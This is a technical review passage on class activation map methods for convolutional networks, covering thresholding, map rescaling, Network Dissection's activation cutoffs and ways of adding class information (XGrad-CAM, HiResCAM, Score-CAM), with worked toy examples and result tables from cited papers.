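| Remedies | Birds: box | Birds: class and box | ImageNet: box | ImageNet: class and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.68 | 37.05 | 59.65 | 41.91 |
| Thresholded pooling | 64.10 | 48.53 | 62.38 | 45.29 |
| Clamping | 64.30 | 44.15 | 60.44 | 42.39 |
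| Percentile | 65.90 | 48.45 | 62.08 | 44.04 |
| Clamping and percentile | 76.42 | 54.30 | 62.77 | 44.40 |
| All three | 80.72 | 61.30 | 62.68 | 45.40 |

On birds, each remedy alone improves the boxes by 10 to 12 points, and all three together improve them by 27. Clamping and the percentile rule together provide 23 of those 27 points and need no retraining. Thresholded pooling also raised the network's classification accuracy on birds from 69.95% to 74.91%, which accounts for part of its gain in the "class and box" column.

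The gains on ImageNet are much smaller. Together, the three remedies add 3 points to box accuracy, though another table in the same paper lists 1.9 points for the same network. Clamping adds less than one point. Bae and colleagues suggest two reasons. Telling bird species apart depends on small details, so the original maps of birds are especially narrow and leave more room for improvement. ImageNet photographs also often contain several objects, and channels with negative weights then tend to fire on the other objects, where the map should be dark.

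The pattern was similar for the other three networks. Averaged over all four, the share of images with both the right class and the right box rose by 14.18 points on birds and 2.84 points on ImageNet.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the boxes

A fixed threshold can favour one map over another even if both rank the cells identically. Squaring the ten values of the example gives 100, 16, 16, 16, 9, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The order is the same, but a cut at 20% of the maximum now keeps one cell instead of five. A cut at 4% restores the original region. A method that performs worse than a rival at 20% may therefore only need a different threshold.

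Researchers usually choose a threshold by trying several on images with annotated boxes. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) object that researchers had been using such annotations to tune settings and select models, even though weakly supervised methods are supposed to work without them. Their protocol tunes every method in the same way. Its box score is the accuracy at whichever threshold works best over the whole dataset. A later version of the score averages the results for IoU cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For datasets with object masks, the protocol measures pixel precision and recall at every threshold and reports the area under the resulting curve.

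Under this protocol, five methods published after CAM were hardly better than CAM, according to *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021). Much of the apparent progress since CAM could therefore have come from thresholds and other settings. The best-threshold score is also somewhat optimistic for every method, since a user without annotated boxes cannot find that threshold.

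### Rescaling before the cut

Even the best threshold is a single number for the whole dataset, so the maps of different images need a common scale. Kim and colleagues compared four ways to rescale a map F:

| Name | Formula |
|---|---|
| Min-max | $(F - \min F)\,/\,(\max F - \min F)$ |
| Max | $F\,/\,\max F$ |
| Percentile | $(F - \min F)\,/\,P_{90}(F - \min F)$ |
| Inferior value removal (IVR) | $(F - P_q(F))\,/\,\max(F - P_q(F))$ |

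The third is the percentile rule of Bae and colleagues, written as a rescaling. The fourth is Kim and colleagues' own proposal, which sets the zero point at a percentile of the map to remove the lowest values.

Min-max scaling, the most popular choice, raises the background too much when a map has a few very negative values. Suppose the object has a value of 0.4, the background is 0 and the lowest cell is −0.1. Scaling puts the background at 0.2. If the lowest cell is −0.4 instead, the background rises to 0.5, and a threshold of 0.35 marks nearly the whole picture as object. Dividing by the maximum leaves the background at zero in both cases. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests on birds, the box was wrong on almost every image whose minimum was below −0.07.

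Maps built from non-negative weights have the opposite problem. They have no negative values, but their background can be well above zero because many channels may respond everywhere. If a mean-weighted map has a background of 5 and an object of 8, dividing by the maximum puts the background at 0.63, while min-max scaling puts it at zero. Kim and colleagues' preference for avoiding min-max scaling therefore doesn't automatically apply to maps weighted by activation statistics.

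Their results for birds, averaged over VGG16, Inception and ResNet-50, show how much the scaling affects the comparison between methods. The scores use the best threshold and the three IoU marks.

| Method | Change to CAM's training | Min-max | Max | Percentile | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | none | 61.13 | 62.37 | 60.23 | 64.29 |
| Hide-and-Seek | hides random patches of the image | 60.58 | 65.37 | 58.09 | 67.85 |
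| ACoL | two classifiers erase each other's bright regions | 59.99 | 59.68 | 59.90 | 61.78 |
| SPG | masks from one layer supervise the layer before | 57.52 | 59.24 | 56.17 | 61.73 |
| ADL | randomly drops the brightest parts of feature maps | 61.14 | 63.40 | 59.65 | 63.94 |
| CutMix | pastes patches from one image into another | 60.83 | 64.14 | 59.90 | 66.80 |

Hide-and-Seek ranks fourth with min-max scaling, first with max scaling and fifth with the percentile, although the networks and the maps before rescaling are the same in each case. Kim and colleagues conclude that all five later methods improve on CAM for birds, but their averages only partly support this. With IVR, which gives the highest scores, only two of the five, Hide-and-Seek and CutMix, beat CAM.

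IVR also had an advantage in this comparison because Kim and colleagues chose its percentile on a validation set with annotated boxes. The best values ranged from the 45th to the 60th percentile on birds and from the 25th to the 35th on ImageNet. IVR at the zeroth percentile is identical to min-max scaling, so tuned IVR should rarely do worse than min-max. On OpenImages, a third dataset, max scaling was better for most methods. Kim and colleagues link this to how much the maps' maxima vary between images relative to their minima. With VGG16, this ratio was 18 on OpenImages and 11 on birds. They recommend max scaling when the ratio is large.

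Bae and colleagues found that the percentile rule improved CAM's boxes on birds by 12 points. When Kim and colleagues gave each rule its best threshold, the percentile rule scored 0.9 points lower than min-max scaling on birds and 1.2 points higher on ImageNet. On OpenImages, it was the worst of the four rules for every method. The two studies trained their networks with different settings, but most of the original gain on birds probably came from replacing a badly placed threshold, not from the percentile itself.

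Clamping has done better in tests. Hide-and-Seek scored 75.31 on birds with clamping and min-max scaling. Without clamping, its best score was 64.63 under the same scaling and 71.77 under any scaling. With clamping, min-max and max scaling gave nearly the same score, presumably because no negative values remained to distort the map. In *Beyond Softmax* (2025), clamping also generally improved both CAM and Grad-CAM on ImageNet for VGG16 and ResNet-50. Those maps came from an extra branch added to the network, so the result may not apply to an ordinary classifier.

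*CREAM* (2022) points out that in CAM the less distinctive parts of an object often have the same values as the background. When they do, no threshold can isolate the whole object, because any threshold low enough to include those parts also includes background.

### Average performance over all thresholds

Cai and Abhayaratne argue that reporting only the best threshold hides how sensitive a method is to that choice. They turned the maps of several methods into object masks for PASCAL VOC 2012 and measured the mean IoU at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

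| Method | Best threshold | Average over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 46.51 | 26.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.83 | 25.64 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.61 | 26.75 |
| Layer-CAM | 54.02 | 26.59 |
| Region-CAM | 60.12 | 38.39 |

Layer-CAM beats CAM by 7.5 points at the best threshold, but it does worse at high thresholds and is slightly behind on average. *Region-CAM* attributes this to merging layers, which leaves only a few positions with high values and many with low ones, so most of the object disappears as the threshold rises.

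The average score across thresholds is also biased. Squaring every map would change the average without changing the order of any positions, and half of the thresholds it includes are above 0.5, which few people would choose. Region-CAM, the new method, averages values within regions of similar features, which raises the values in weak parts of an object and so improves its scores at high thresholds. The best-threshold column is more useful to someone who can tune the threshold on annotated images. For someone who must guess the threshold, the full curve of scores against thresholds is more useful than either number.

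### Rescaling single feature maps

Score-CAM rescales each feature map with the min-max formula before using it as a mask on the input image. ScoreCAM++ replaces the rescaling step. The argument, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, is that min-max scaling can hide the difference between high-priority and low-priority activations, and that a stronger function, especially the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), separates them more clearly.

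Min-max scaling loses information about how strongly each feature map responds. A map that peaks at 0.1 and one that peaks at 10 both become masks that peak at 1, so a weak response hides as little of the image as a strong one. Applying tanh directly to the activations would instead give peaks of 0.10 and 1.00.

The effect of tanh within a single feature map depends on the scale of the activations. Min-max scaling turns the values 10, 4, 3, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Tanh turns the same values into 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.76 and 0, which separates the middle values clearly from zero but also moves the 1 closer to the 10. Tanh acts here as a soft threshold near 1, much as the normal-distribution rescaling of SMOE Scale maps acts as a soft threshold at each map's mean. A layer whose activations are all above 3 would become almost uniformly bright.

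Eshghi and colleagues report that ScoreCAM++ had a much lower Average Drop than Score-CAM on ImageNet with VGG-19. This result alone is weak evidence that the important regions stand out better, because tanh can brighten large parts of a feature map and bright maps tend to score better on Average Drop.

### When a unit has fired

For Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, the threshold determines what a channel appears to detect. The method marks every position where the channel exceeds $T_k$ and compares the marked area with human annotations of concepts such as "sky" or "car". The channel, or unit, gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU over the dataset:

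$$\mathrm{IoU}(k, C) = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap S_C(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup S_C(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the marked area in image x and $S_C(x)$ is the area annotated with concept C.

Setting a separate threshold for each channel removes the differences in scale that affect weights based on the mean or variance. Every channel is then active at 0.5% of positions, which on a 7 by 7 grid is about one cell in every four images. The threshold also limits the IoU a channel can reach. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, even a channel that fires only on that concept can't have an IoU above 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. Concepts that cover about 0.5% of the pixels can score highest, so the threshold influences which labels are chosen.

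La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the top 0.5% of activations gives only a partial view of a unit. When they lowered the threshold, colour labels became more common and object labels less common. They attribute this shift to units recognising different concepts at different activation levels. A lower threshold also marks larger areas, which would favour larger concepts, but they found that colours and objects have similar average areas.

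Their method divides a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means clustering, which extends the idea behind Otsu's method from two groups to five. It then finds a compositional label for each range, combining up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". The main experiments used the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes.

| Activation range | Average IoU of the labels | Units with an unspecialised label | Predictions changed by masking |
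|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | not reported | 12.9% |

The method also produces unspecialised labels, such as "black or blue or grey", for untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the lowest activations mostly don't correspond to any particular concept. In the higher ranges, they found that the concepts progressed from general ones, such as buildings or sky, to more specific objects. The lower activations often surrounded the object that the higher ones marked.

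La Rosa and colleagues also checked by hand whether the labels of 128 units were related. Earlier work, based only on the highest activations, had found unrelated concepts in 31% of units. Over all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues found them in about 85%, although they warn that this judgement is subjective. A unit that seems to detect only streets at its highest activations may respond to quite different things at lower ones.

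The last column of the table is their evidence that the network uses the lower ranges. They set the activations in one range to zero and counted how often the prediction changed. The middle ranges mattered about as much as the top 0.5%. However, the ranges differ in size and the top 0.5% is very small, so each of its activations probably matters far more than one from a middle range. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions even though its labels were nearly all unspecialised, so some of the effect in every row may come from disturbing the layer rather than removing a concept.

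Scores in the IoU column are highest in the lowest range because the labels there are broad and overlap easily with large marked areas. Those labels also carry the least information, so the high scores are not evidence for the lower ranges either. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) nevertheless restates the case for the lower activations partly on the grounds of label quality, arguing that nothing about the quality of the explanations justifies ignoring them.

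Later work has tended to accept the objection without fully answering it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) also found that lower activation ranges affect predictions, and criticises Network Dissection for treating activations as either on or off. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports its scores separately for each range. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) still uses the old threshold of the top 0.5% by default, but repeats its main test on the wider top range used by La Rosa and colleagues. In both settings, more than 30% of the labels from the standard search were not the best available, so a unit's label can depend on both the search method and the threshold.

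*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) assigns each concept a range of activations instead of assuming that higher is always better. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a unit's activations on examples of the concept, and sets the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ. If a unit averages 4 on a concept with a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 2, activations between 2 and 6 count as that concept and an activation of 10 does not. The method applies to a network's hidden state vectors, not to feature maps, and it needs examples labelled with each concept.

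The findings about low activations also matter for statistics that count zeros. CroW's sparsity weight counts a channel as active wherever its activation is positive, even in the lowest range, which La Rosa and colleagues found to be unspecialised in 93% of units. Counting only activations above a threshold such as Network Dissection's $T_k$ would exclude these low activations. But a channel exceeds $T_k$ at only 0.5% of positions, so most channels would have a count of zero in most images, and a sparsity weight would need a lower threshold.

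## Adding the class to statistics that do not contain it

A better threshold can sharpen the outline of a region, but it can't show whether the outlined animal raised the network's score for "cat" or for "dog". Several methods add class information to activation statistics, but most lose some of the statistics' advantages, such as needing only one forward pass.

### Where the class enters the calculation

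The derivation of CAM left out the linear layer's bias $b^c$. With the bias included, the class score of a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w^c_k\,\bar A^k, \qquad \bar A^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The index c appears on the bias and the weights but not on the means, because the network computes its feature maps before any class score. A saliency map computed from activations alone, whether from means, entropies or singular vectors, is therefore the same for every class.

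Channel k contributes $w^c_k \bar A^k$ to the score, and the mean alone does not determine the size or sign of this product. A channel with a mean of 10 and a weight of 0.01 adds 0.1, while one with a mean of 1 and a weight of −0.5 subtracts 0.5. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) compares the final layer to a linear regression. The coefficients of a regression describe the model in general, and each coefficient times its input explains one prediction, but an activation statistic supplies only the input.

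Suppose a photograph shows a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right. One channel responds only to the cat and another only to the dog, each with an activation of 4, so both means are 1. The two channels have weights of 2 and −1 for the class "cat" and −1 and 2 for "dog". Both classes have a bias of 0.5.

| Position | Cat channel | Dog channel | Mean-weighted map, either class | CAM for "cat" | CAM for "dog" |
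|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 8 |

The mean-weighted map marks both animals equally for both questions. Weights based on the maximum, variance, entropy or sparsity can't separate the animals either, because the two channels have the same values in different places. SMOE Scale gives both corners the same score. Eigen-CAM has no unique map, since the two channels tie for the main direction, but its map wouldn't depend on the question.

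The classifier's weights do separate the animals. After the ReLU, the "cat" map is positive only in the top left corner and the "dog" map only in the bottom right. Before the ReLU, the "cat" map averages (8 − 4)/4 = 1, and adding the bias gives the class score of 1.5.

If the dog's activation were 8 instead of 4, the mean-weighted map would have a value of 16 at the dog and 4 at the cat. Someone who asked about the cat would then get a map dominated by the dog.

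### Multiplying by a class map

The simplest repair keeps the statistic as it is and multiplies the finished map by a class-specific one. Mundhenk and colleagues do this with their merged SMOE Scale map S and a Grad-CAM++ map $C^c$, both with values between 0 and 1. They also propose a "non-class" map, which uses the inverse of the Grad-CAM++ map:

$$P^c_{ij} = S_{ij}\,C^c_{ij}, \qquad N^c_{ij} = S_{ij}\,(1 - C^c_{ij})$$

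The two maps add up to S, so they divide the saliency at each position between the class and everything else. For the cat and dog, the rescaling that Mundhenk and colleagues apply to each layer makes S 0.84 at each animal and 0.16 in each empty corner. If $C^c$ is 1 at the cat and 0 elsewhere, the class map is 0.84 at the cat and 0 elsewhere. The non-class map is 0.84 at the dog, 0.16 in each empty corner and 0 at the cat.

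The non-class map can't distinguish evidence against the class from activity that the classifier ignored. In the example, the dog channel has a weight of −1 for "cat", so the dog lowered the "cat" score from 2.5 to 1.5. Mundhenk and colleagues' description of the map as showing what the network responded to but played no part in the class decision is therefore too strong. They give examples of the non-class map but test only the class product, which scored better than either of its two factors when they retrained networks on masked images.

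The Grad-CAM++ map was computed for the class with the highest score, not the true class, because using the true label would have given the product an unfair advantage. Grad-CAM++ adds little computation because it needs gradients only for the last few layers, and SMOE Scale provides the fine detail without a full backward pass.

All the class information in the product comes from Grad-CAM++, which may be a poor source. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They showed five people a pair of class-specific visualisations for each of 100 photographs that contained exactly two classes. People could also answer "both" or "none", which counted as wrong. About 31% of answers were correct for Grad-CAM++, compared with 70% to 71% for Grad-CAM and two other methods.

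This test is quite close to the SMOE Scale product. Each visualisation was the product of a map and Guided Backprop, a gradient method that gives fine detail and, according to Draelos and Carin, isn't class-specific in practice. In both cases, a coarse class map has to select from a fine map that carries little or no class information. But Fu and colleagues used VGG16, and the result could differ for the ResNet-50 that Mundhenk and colleagues used.

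A likely reason for the poor result is that Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients. Suppose a third channel responds to fur on both animals with an activation of 4 and has a weight of 1 for "cat". The CAM values for "cat" are then 12 at the cat and 0 at the dog, where the dog channel's negative weight cancels the fur channel's contribution. Without negative weights, the values are 12 and 4. Grad-CAM++ may also be unstable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues from the Grad-CAM++ formula that the map can change abruptly when an intermediate quantity changes sign, and a product would change with it.

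For a network like ResNet-50, a plain CAM would avoid both problems because it keeps the negative weights and can take them directly from the classifier, without gradients.

### Weighting gradients by activations

XGrad-CAM, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, uses an activation statistic inside the channel weight. Grad-CAM gives every position the same say when it averages a channel's gradients. XGrad-CAM weights each gradient by the position's share of the channel's total activation:

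$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{m,n}A^k_{mn}}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The gradient supplies the class information, and the activations determine where the method reads the gradient. A large gradient therefore has no influence at a position where the channel is inactive.

Fu and colleagues derive this weight from two requirements. Sensitivity means that a channel's total contribution to the map should equal the fall in the class score when the channel is set to zero. Conservation means that the values of the whole map should add up to the class score. They start from an identity that holds at any layer of a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU:

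$$y^c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}A^k_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

where ε collects the effects of the biases in later layers. The identity holds because each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero, so the rest of the network is a linear function for small changes to the image. The code that Fu and colleagues published includes a script that checks the identity for any image.

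Multiplying the XGrad-CAM weight by the channel's total activation gives the sum of gradient times activation over the channel, so the whole map adds up to the class score $y^c$ minus $\varepsilon$. Fu and colleagues drop $\varepsilon$ and a second correction term because both were small on average in the last layers of five networks. Both terms are large in shallow layers, so the derivation supports the method only for deep layers.

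The sum in the identity also suggests a map that doesn't average gradients at all. This is Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM, the same calculation as the linear approximation that Rebuffi and colleagues tested at several layers:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}A^k_{ij}$$

The table applies the three methods to the toy layer used earlier for Grad-CAM, before the final ReLU.

| Position | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM | HiResCAM |
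|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.0 | 1.83 | 2.2 |
| Top right | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Bottom left | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

XGrad-CAM raises channel 1's weight from 0.3 to (4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4)/6 = 0.53 and lowers channel 2's from −0.2 to −0.3. Its map has the same total as HiResCAM's but spreads it differently over the positions, because each channel still has a single weight.

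HiResCAM has a stronger guarantee for a network whose last feature maps feed directly into one fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every channel and position, and the gradient equals that weight, so each value in the map is exactly what that position added to the class score. Grad-CAM averages the weights over positions, so it can highlight positions that added nothing. Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM often makes the highlighted area larger and smoother than it should be. *Through the Static* (2025) uses HiResCAM to explain classifiers that take malware as images.

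Fu and colleagues measured how far each method departs from the two requirements on ImageNet with VGG16. XGrad-CAM reduced the error in sensitivity from Grad-CAM's 0.313 to 0.085 and the error in conservation from 0.303 to 0.051. The maps improved much less. Masking the brightest 20% of each map lowered the network's confidence by 49.1% for XGrad-CAM, 46.9% for Grad-CAM and 49.4% for Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ did badly in the test with two classes but came first here because most ImageNet images contain only one class.

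In the two-class test, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM performed similarly, at about 70% and 71%. Weighting by activation therefore brings the map closer to the class score but doesn't make it more class-specific. It needs almost no computation beyond Grad-CAM's backward pass. Both methods took 0.021 seconds per image, compared with 0.735 seconds for Ablation-CAM.

XGrad-CAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling, because a channel's gradient doesn't vary with position there. *Functional ultrasound imaging combined with machine learning for whole-brain analysis* (Deighton, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applies XGrad-CAM to such a network, which distinguishes mice given the drug MK-801 from mice given saline. The maps highlighted the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, among other regions. If Deighton and colleagues used the feature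 maps that enter the pooling layer, as seems likely, their XGrad-CAM maps are ordinary CAM maps.

### The guidance map of Fahim and colleagues

In *Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation*, Fahim, Saqib and colleagues (2022) start from the simplest activation map, the unweighted sum of all feature maps. They say this sum can mark the object after careful tuning if the image contains one class, but fails if it contains two, as they show with a photograph of a cat and a dog. They add that averaging gradients, as Grad-CAM does, also leaves traces of the wrong animal in the map.

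Their remedy is a "global guidance map", which is HiResCAM's map after a ReLU. They multiply every feature map by it before applying Grad-CAM's weights:

$$G^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\right), \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k\,(G^c\odot A^k)\right)$$

where ⊙ multiplies values at the same position. The guidance map is the same for every channel and never negative, so it can move outside the sum. The result is simply the guidance map times the Grad-CAM map. In the toy layer, it has the values 2.2 at the top left, 0.48 at the bottom left and zero on the right. The bottom left position drops to 22% of the maximum, compared with 60% in Grad-CAM's map.

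Fahim and colleagues compared this final map with nine other methods, using ResNet-50 and a few thousand randomly chosen images per dataset. The map ranked first on six of seven measures on PASCAL VOC 2012, three of four on COCO and all four on ImageNet. The table gives some of the PASCAL VOC results, in percent. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the map's region and the object, divided by the sum of their areas.

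| Method | Pointing game | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 33.6 | 28.2 | 8.2 |
| XGrad-CAM | 37.3 | 29.3 | 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 47.3 | 34.2 | 11.2 |
| Relevance-CAM | 53.2 | 41.1 | 12.1 |
| Fahim and colleagues | 59.5 | 43.2 | 13.2 |

The formula alone is unlikely to explain the gain in the pointing game. At ResNet-50's last layer, the guidance map equals the Grad-CAM map, so the final map is Grad-CAM's map squared. Squaring makes a map more concentrated but doesn't move its brightest point, so it can't change the pointing game score. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should also be identical at this layer, yet their scores differ by almost four points. The methods probably differed in the layer they used or in how they smoothed and enlarged the map. Fahim and colleagues mention a carefully designed enlargement step but did not test its effect separately.

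The overlap scores also seem inconsistent with each other. If both measures came from the same regions, an average Dice score of 43.2% would imply an average IoU of at least 27.6%, more than twice the reported figure. The other rows have the same problem.

Fahim and colleagues offer only selected pictures as direct evidence that summed activations work for one class but fail for two, and that the guidance map removes the second class. They report no scores for the summed activations or for the guidance map alone, and no separate results for images with two classes. Many images in PASCAL VOC and COCO contain several classes, so good results on those datasets support the claims indirectly.

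One of these pictures shows two albatrosses on water. When Fahim and colleagues asked for the class "ruddy turnstone", a different bird, their map marked the surrounding stones and water, while Grad-CAM++ still marked the albatrosses. They found that most ruddy turnstones in ImageNet stand on stony shores and concluded that the network had learned the background. This conclusion is plausible, and they could not have reached it from a class-blind map. They could have tested it by removing the stones from the image and measuring the "ruddy turnstone" score.

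### Using feature maps as masks

Score-CAM gets its class information from the network's output, without using gradients. Wang and colleagues give an example of why they distrust gradients as a measure of importance. In one image, the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score less than two maps with smaller weights when each served as a mask. Score-CAM therefore measures the effect of each mask directly:

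1. The program enlarges feature map k to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.
2. It multiplies the image by this mask, so that only the regions where the channel is active remain visible.
3. It runs the network on the masked image and records the output for class c, minus the output for a baseline image.
4. After doing this for every channel, it uses the results as channel weights and adds up the feature maps.

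The activations show what the network detects, and the class score sets each channel's weight. This works only if the network's output separates the classes well. Suppose the mask from the cat channel scores 8 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". The mask from the dog channel also scores 8 for "cat", because dogs have fur and ears too, and it scores 12 for "dog". If the raw "cat" scores are the weights, both channels get a weight of 8, and the "cat" map highlights both animals.

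Softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of the other classes. With only these two classes, the probability of "cat" is 0.98 under the first mask and 0.02 under the second, so the map marks the cat. Wang and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of a dog and a cat, where the "cat" map covered both animals with raw scores but only the cat with softmax. In another photograph, the map located the cat even though the network gave "tiger cat" a probability of only 0.2%.

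The exact method is somewhat unclear because the paper describes the weight as the output after softmax, but its printed algorithm takes the raw score and applies softmax across the channels. In the example, this would give both channels a weight of 0.5 for "cat" and fail to separate the animals. A new implementation should therefore apply softmax across the classes and use the result as the weight.

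*Poly-CAM* proposes a weight based on how far the class probability falls when a mask hides the channel's region, and another that combines this fall with the rise that Score-CAM uses. The combined weight needs two runs of the network per channel, twice as many as Score-CAM. For one image at the last layer of ResNet-50, that is 4,096 runs.

### Gathering statistics for each class

Computing an activation statistic separately for the images of each class can also make it class-specific. In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) did this for InceptionV1 on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. They wanted to summarise how a network represents a whole class, not to draw saliency maps.

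For each image and layer, Summit takes the maximum of every feature map. Hohman and colleagues chose this over the mean because averaging can dilute a strong response in a small area. The program divides the maxima by their sum and marks the channels with the largest shares until their combined share reaches 3%. For every class, it then counts the images in which it marked each channel. This produces a table with one row per class and one column per channel, and requires only one forward pass per image.

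Marking a fixed number of channels per image would be simpler, but it would treat an image with one dominant channel the same as an image with many similar channels. The rule based on shares adapts to the image. Both rules record only whether a channel was marked, not how strongly it responded.

These counts could serve as channel weights for a class-specific map, although Hohman and colleagues did not use them this way. Raw counts would favour channels that are common to many classes. Suppose the cat, dog and fur channels are marked in 80%, 10% and 90% of cat images, and in 10%, 80% and 90% of dog images. In the photograph with both animals, with all activations at 4, the raw "cat" weights give 6.8 at the cat and 4.0 at the dog. Subtracting the "dog" frequencies leaves weights of 0.7, −0.7 and 0, and the map becomes 2.8 at the cat and −2.8 at the dog. The map is class-specific mainly because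 of this comparison with another class, and DiffCAM relies similarly on comparison with a reference group.

The method needs one pass over a labelled dataset. After that, each new image needs no gradients or extra runs. This is no advantage for the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, because the classifier's weights are available without a dataset. Counts could be more useful in earlier layers, which have no classifier weights.

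But a count only shows that a feature often accompanies a class. Summit found that a channel that responds to hands holding fish is often active in images of tench, a fish that anglers often pose with. Hohman and colleagues write that the prediction depends on this feature. That may well be true, but the channel would be active just as often in tench images if the classifier gave it a weight of zero. Summit also estimates how strongly channels influence the next layer, but its graph ends at the last convolutional block and doesn't include the class score.

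### When a class-blind map is the better choice

All these repairs require a target class. A self-supervised network learns from unlabelled images, for example by recognising that two altered copies come from the same photograph, and it outputs a list of features instead of class scores. Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, propose making maps from raw activations, without labels, and describe such maps as particularly effective for these networks. *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024) also separates label-dependent methods, such as Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, from label-independent ones, and tests the label-dependent methods only on classifiers.

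Grad-CAM can still be used when a network has no classes, because its weights can be computed from any single number the network produces. Some researchers use the contrastive loss, which measures how well a network matches copies of the same image and separates different images. *Exploring Unsupervised Cell Recognition with Prior Self-activation Maps* (2023) averages the gradients of a self-supervised network's output and clusters the resulting maps into foreground and background to find cells. In each case, the map explains whichever output the designer chose. An activation statistic doesn't require this choice, but it also doesn't show what the bright regions are evidence for.

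Class-blind maps can also help when a classifier is wrong. Users normally request a map for the class with the highest score, and so assume that it is correct. If the network had labelled the albatrosses as ruddy turnstones, the default map from Fahim and colleagues' method would have marked stones and water, even though both birds were in plain view. A class-blind map may still mark the birds if they produce the strongest activations. Muhammad and Yeasin designed Eigen-CAM for this situation.

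In this case, the class map fails to locate the object, but it shows that the stones explain the network's mistake. The class-blind map doesn't show this. Comparing the two maps can narrow down the cause. If the class-blind map covers the birds and the class map doesn't, the layer responded to the birds, and the problem may lie in how the classifier weighted that response. If neither map covers the birds, the network may have lost the information about them in an earlier layer.

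## How activation statistics compare with gradient weights

A class-blind map and a class-specific map may well mark the same region in a photograph of a single object. Comparisons on such photographs show how much a gradient weight adds to an activation statistic when there is no other object to mark by mistake.

### Locating a single object

Karjauv and Albayrak tested the simplest statistic, the mean. Their method, LaFAM, averages the activations across channels at each position, then min-max normalizes the resulting map and enlarges it to the size of the image. They compared it with Grad-CAM on a supervised ResNet-50, where both methods sum the same 2,048 feature maps from the last layer. LaFAM weights the maps equally, while Grad-CAM uses the classifier's weights for the predicted class and then applies a ReLU. The gap between their scores is therefore a fair measure of what the class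 weights contribute.

The test images were 11,294 photographs from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with object masks, and 753 from PASCAL VOC 2012. Besides the pointing game, Karjauv and Albayrak used these measures:

- **Mass accuracy** is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the mask.
- **Rank accuracy** takes as many of the brightest pixels as the mask contains and gives the share that lie inside it.
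- **Top-K intersection** does the same with a fixed number of pixels.
- **AUC** is the probability that a random pixel inside the mask is brighter than a random pixel outside it.
- **Sparseness** is high if a few pixels hold most of the map's value, wherever they lie.

| Measure (higher is better) | ImageNet-S: Grad-CAM | ImageNet-S: LaFAM | VOC: Grad-CAM | VOC: LaFAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 94.00 | 90.67 | 90.83 | 91.23 |
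| Mass accuracy | 50.28 | 45.89 | 40.44 | 37.13 |
| Rank accuracy | 62.22 | 59.50 | 53.53 | 53.94 |
| Top-K intersection | 75.07 | 69.09 | 65.46 | 63.42 |
| AUC | 83.12 | 80.45 | 82.87 | 84.00 |
| Sparseness | 42.74 | 34.82 | 44.39 | 36.20 |

Grad-CAM scores better than LaFAM on all six measures on ImageNet-S. It leads the pointing game by about 376 images, too many to be due to chance. On PASCAL VOC, each method scores better on three measures, and LaFAM leads the pointing game by three images, with 687 hits to Grad-CAM's 684.

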